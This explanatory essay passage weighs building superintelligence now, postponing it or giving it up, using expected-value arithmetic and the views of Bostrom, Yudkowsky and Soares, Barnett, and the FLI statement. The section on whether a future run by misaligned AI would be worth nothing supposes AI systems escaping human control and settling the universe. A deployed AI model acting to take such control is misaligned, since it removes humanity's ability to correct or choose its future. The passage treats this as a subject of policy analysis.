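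Ordinary automation could also make waiting for superintelligence much less dangerous for people alive today. Bostrom imagines that medicine without superintelligence cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry about as much risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. Bostrom accepts that this could push back the best date for launching superintelligence considerably, but one reader complained that he never estimates how likely it is.

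### When giving it up beats building it now

Unlike postponing superintelligence, giving it up for ever limits a civilisation to the share of achievable value, v, that it can secure by other means. This share depends heavily on the theory of value. Let p be the chance that building superintelligence now ends well. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, building it now is worth p on average and giving it up is worth v, so giving it up is better only if v is greater than p.

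If v is 0.01, a civilisation that had to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it should build it even if the chance of disaster were 98%. If v is 0.5, it should build it only if the chance of disaster is below 50%. Two people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is could therefore disagree about renouncing it, because one of them values a future without it much more highly.

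Failure might not be worth exactly nothing. If it is worth w, building now is better when

p > (v − w) ÷ (1 − w)

| Value of failure (w) | Chance of success needed if v = 0.01 | Chance of success needed if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as success is good) | 50.5% | 75% |
| −0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.05 | any | 47% |

A small chance of a terrible outcome can matter more than the exact value of v. When v is 0.01, changing the value of failure from 0 to −0.1 raises the required chance of success tenfold. For people who care mainly about suffering, this is probably the most important number in the table.

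Success might also be worth much less than 1. MacAskill thinks a future where humanity survives would realise only 5% to 10% of the achievable value on average. If a successful launch led to a future worth 10%, and failure were worth nothing, a civilisation with v at 0.01 would need a 10% chance of success instead of 1%. With v at 0.5, even a guaranteed success would make things worse. But it seems unlikely that people with ordinary tools would do so much better than people with superintelligence usually would, unless superintelligence tends to lock in bad values.

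### Would a future run by misaligned AI be worth nothing?

In *Losing the Future*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that there is significantly less than a 50% chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and an even lower chance that it would care about happy experiences. They don't think consciousness makes a mind more efficient, so they doubt that a conscious mind would appear by accident. If an AI did value happiness and filled the galaxies with the smallest brains that can feel pleasure, they would still consider this a tragedy compared with a future full of varied lives.

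Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, took the opposite side in a 2025 post, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*. He argued that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the universe empty, whereas misaligned AI would leave it full of AI, which might settle the stars as thoroughly as people would have. If these systems had experiences or preferences that mattered, a utilitarian who doesn't favour humans would have to count them too. Barnett concluded that Bostrom's 2003 argument for safety applies to AI only if there is some reason to think that a future run by AI would be worth much less than a human one.

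One reply is that such reasons exist and are utilitarian. AI might not be conscious, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. Even if it is, a civilisation that doesn't try to create good lives will probably create far fewer of them than one that does, particularly if the best use of a star is thousands of times better than an ordinary use. Barnett doubts that humans are so much better at this, given how they treat farm animals. Few people want whatever turns out to be good, so human control might not lead to anything close to the best use of stars either.

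Another reply is that creating misaligned AI would be practically irreversible, while waiting leaves the choice open. On this view, making a wonderful future slightly more likely matters much more than reaching it ten years sooner. If the only downside of waiting were lost galaxies, this reply would hold even if such an AI used the universe nearly as well as people would, because a decade's delay would lose only about one part in 500 million of the galaxies we could reach.

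Other dangers make the comparison closer. Suppose that success is worth 10% of the achievable value, failure is worth 5%, and each is equally likely. Building now is then worth 7.5% on average. A ten-year wait with a yearly risk of 0.1% loses about a hundredth of that, so the chance of success has to rise by at least 1.5 percentage points to compensate. If failure were worth nothing, half a percentage point would be enough. In this example, Barnett's assumption triples the safety progress needed to justify waiting. That weakens the case for delay but doesn't refute it, since a decade of safety research might easily raise the chance of success by more than 1.5 percentage points.

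### Pauses that might never end

Most supporters of a halt want to build superintelligence later, an option that the choice between now and never leaves out. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the chance of success is 50% today but would be 90% after a century of research. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity has about a 90.5% chance of surviving the century, so waiting is worth 0.905 × 0.9, or about 0.81. That is better than building now, which is worth 0.5, and better than giving up superintelligence unless v is above 0.81. If a century of research raised the chance of success only to 52%, waiting would be worth about 0.47, and building now would be slightly better.

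Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date. They put p close to zero, so even a poor future without superintelligence would be better than building it now. But Soares also puts v low, so for him a halt makes sense mainly as a way to prepare for a better attempt.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is more explicit about when a ban should end. It calls for a prohibition that governments would lift only after there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. It is therefore a proposal to postpone superintelligence, and its second condition partly meets Häggström's demand for consent. But it also has no deadline, so the prohibition would become permanent if scientists never agreed or the public never supported development.

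Bostrom lists a pause becoming permanent among the ways it could go wrong, and he thinks the danger depends on how the pause works. A leading company that pauses alone will resume development when a rival catches up. A strict international ban is the most likely to become permanent because it leaves nowhere for development to continue. Enforcing it could also help create a totalitarian world government. Such a ban may be more achievable than it looks. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord believes that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, once existing systems make its danger obvious.

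In Bostrom's basic model, people who consider only their own lifespans wouldn't postpone superintelligence for ever, because each year of safety progress shortens the remaining wait by exactly a year. One of his readers suggested that they would, because each year they would calculate the same wait again. Bostrom describes a more realistic way for postponement to become permanent. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and after those decades others like them will have taken over.

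How much this matters depends on v. In the example above, suppose that after the century-long pause there is a chance k that nobody ever lifts the ban. The pause is then worth

0.905 × [(1 − k) × 0.9 + k × v]

If ordinary automation would secure 1% of the achievable value (v = 0.01), a pause is worse than building now when the chance that it never ends (k) is above 39%. If automation would secure half (v = 0.5), a pause is worse only when k is above 87%. People who expect automation to secure half of the value can therefore support a pause even if they think it will probably never end. People who expect automation to secure almost nothing need to be fairly confident that someone will eventually lift the ban.
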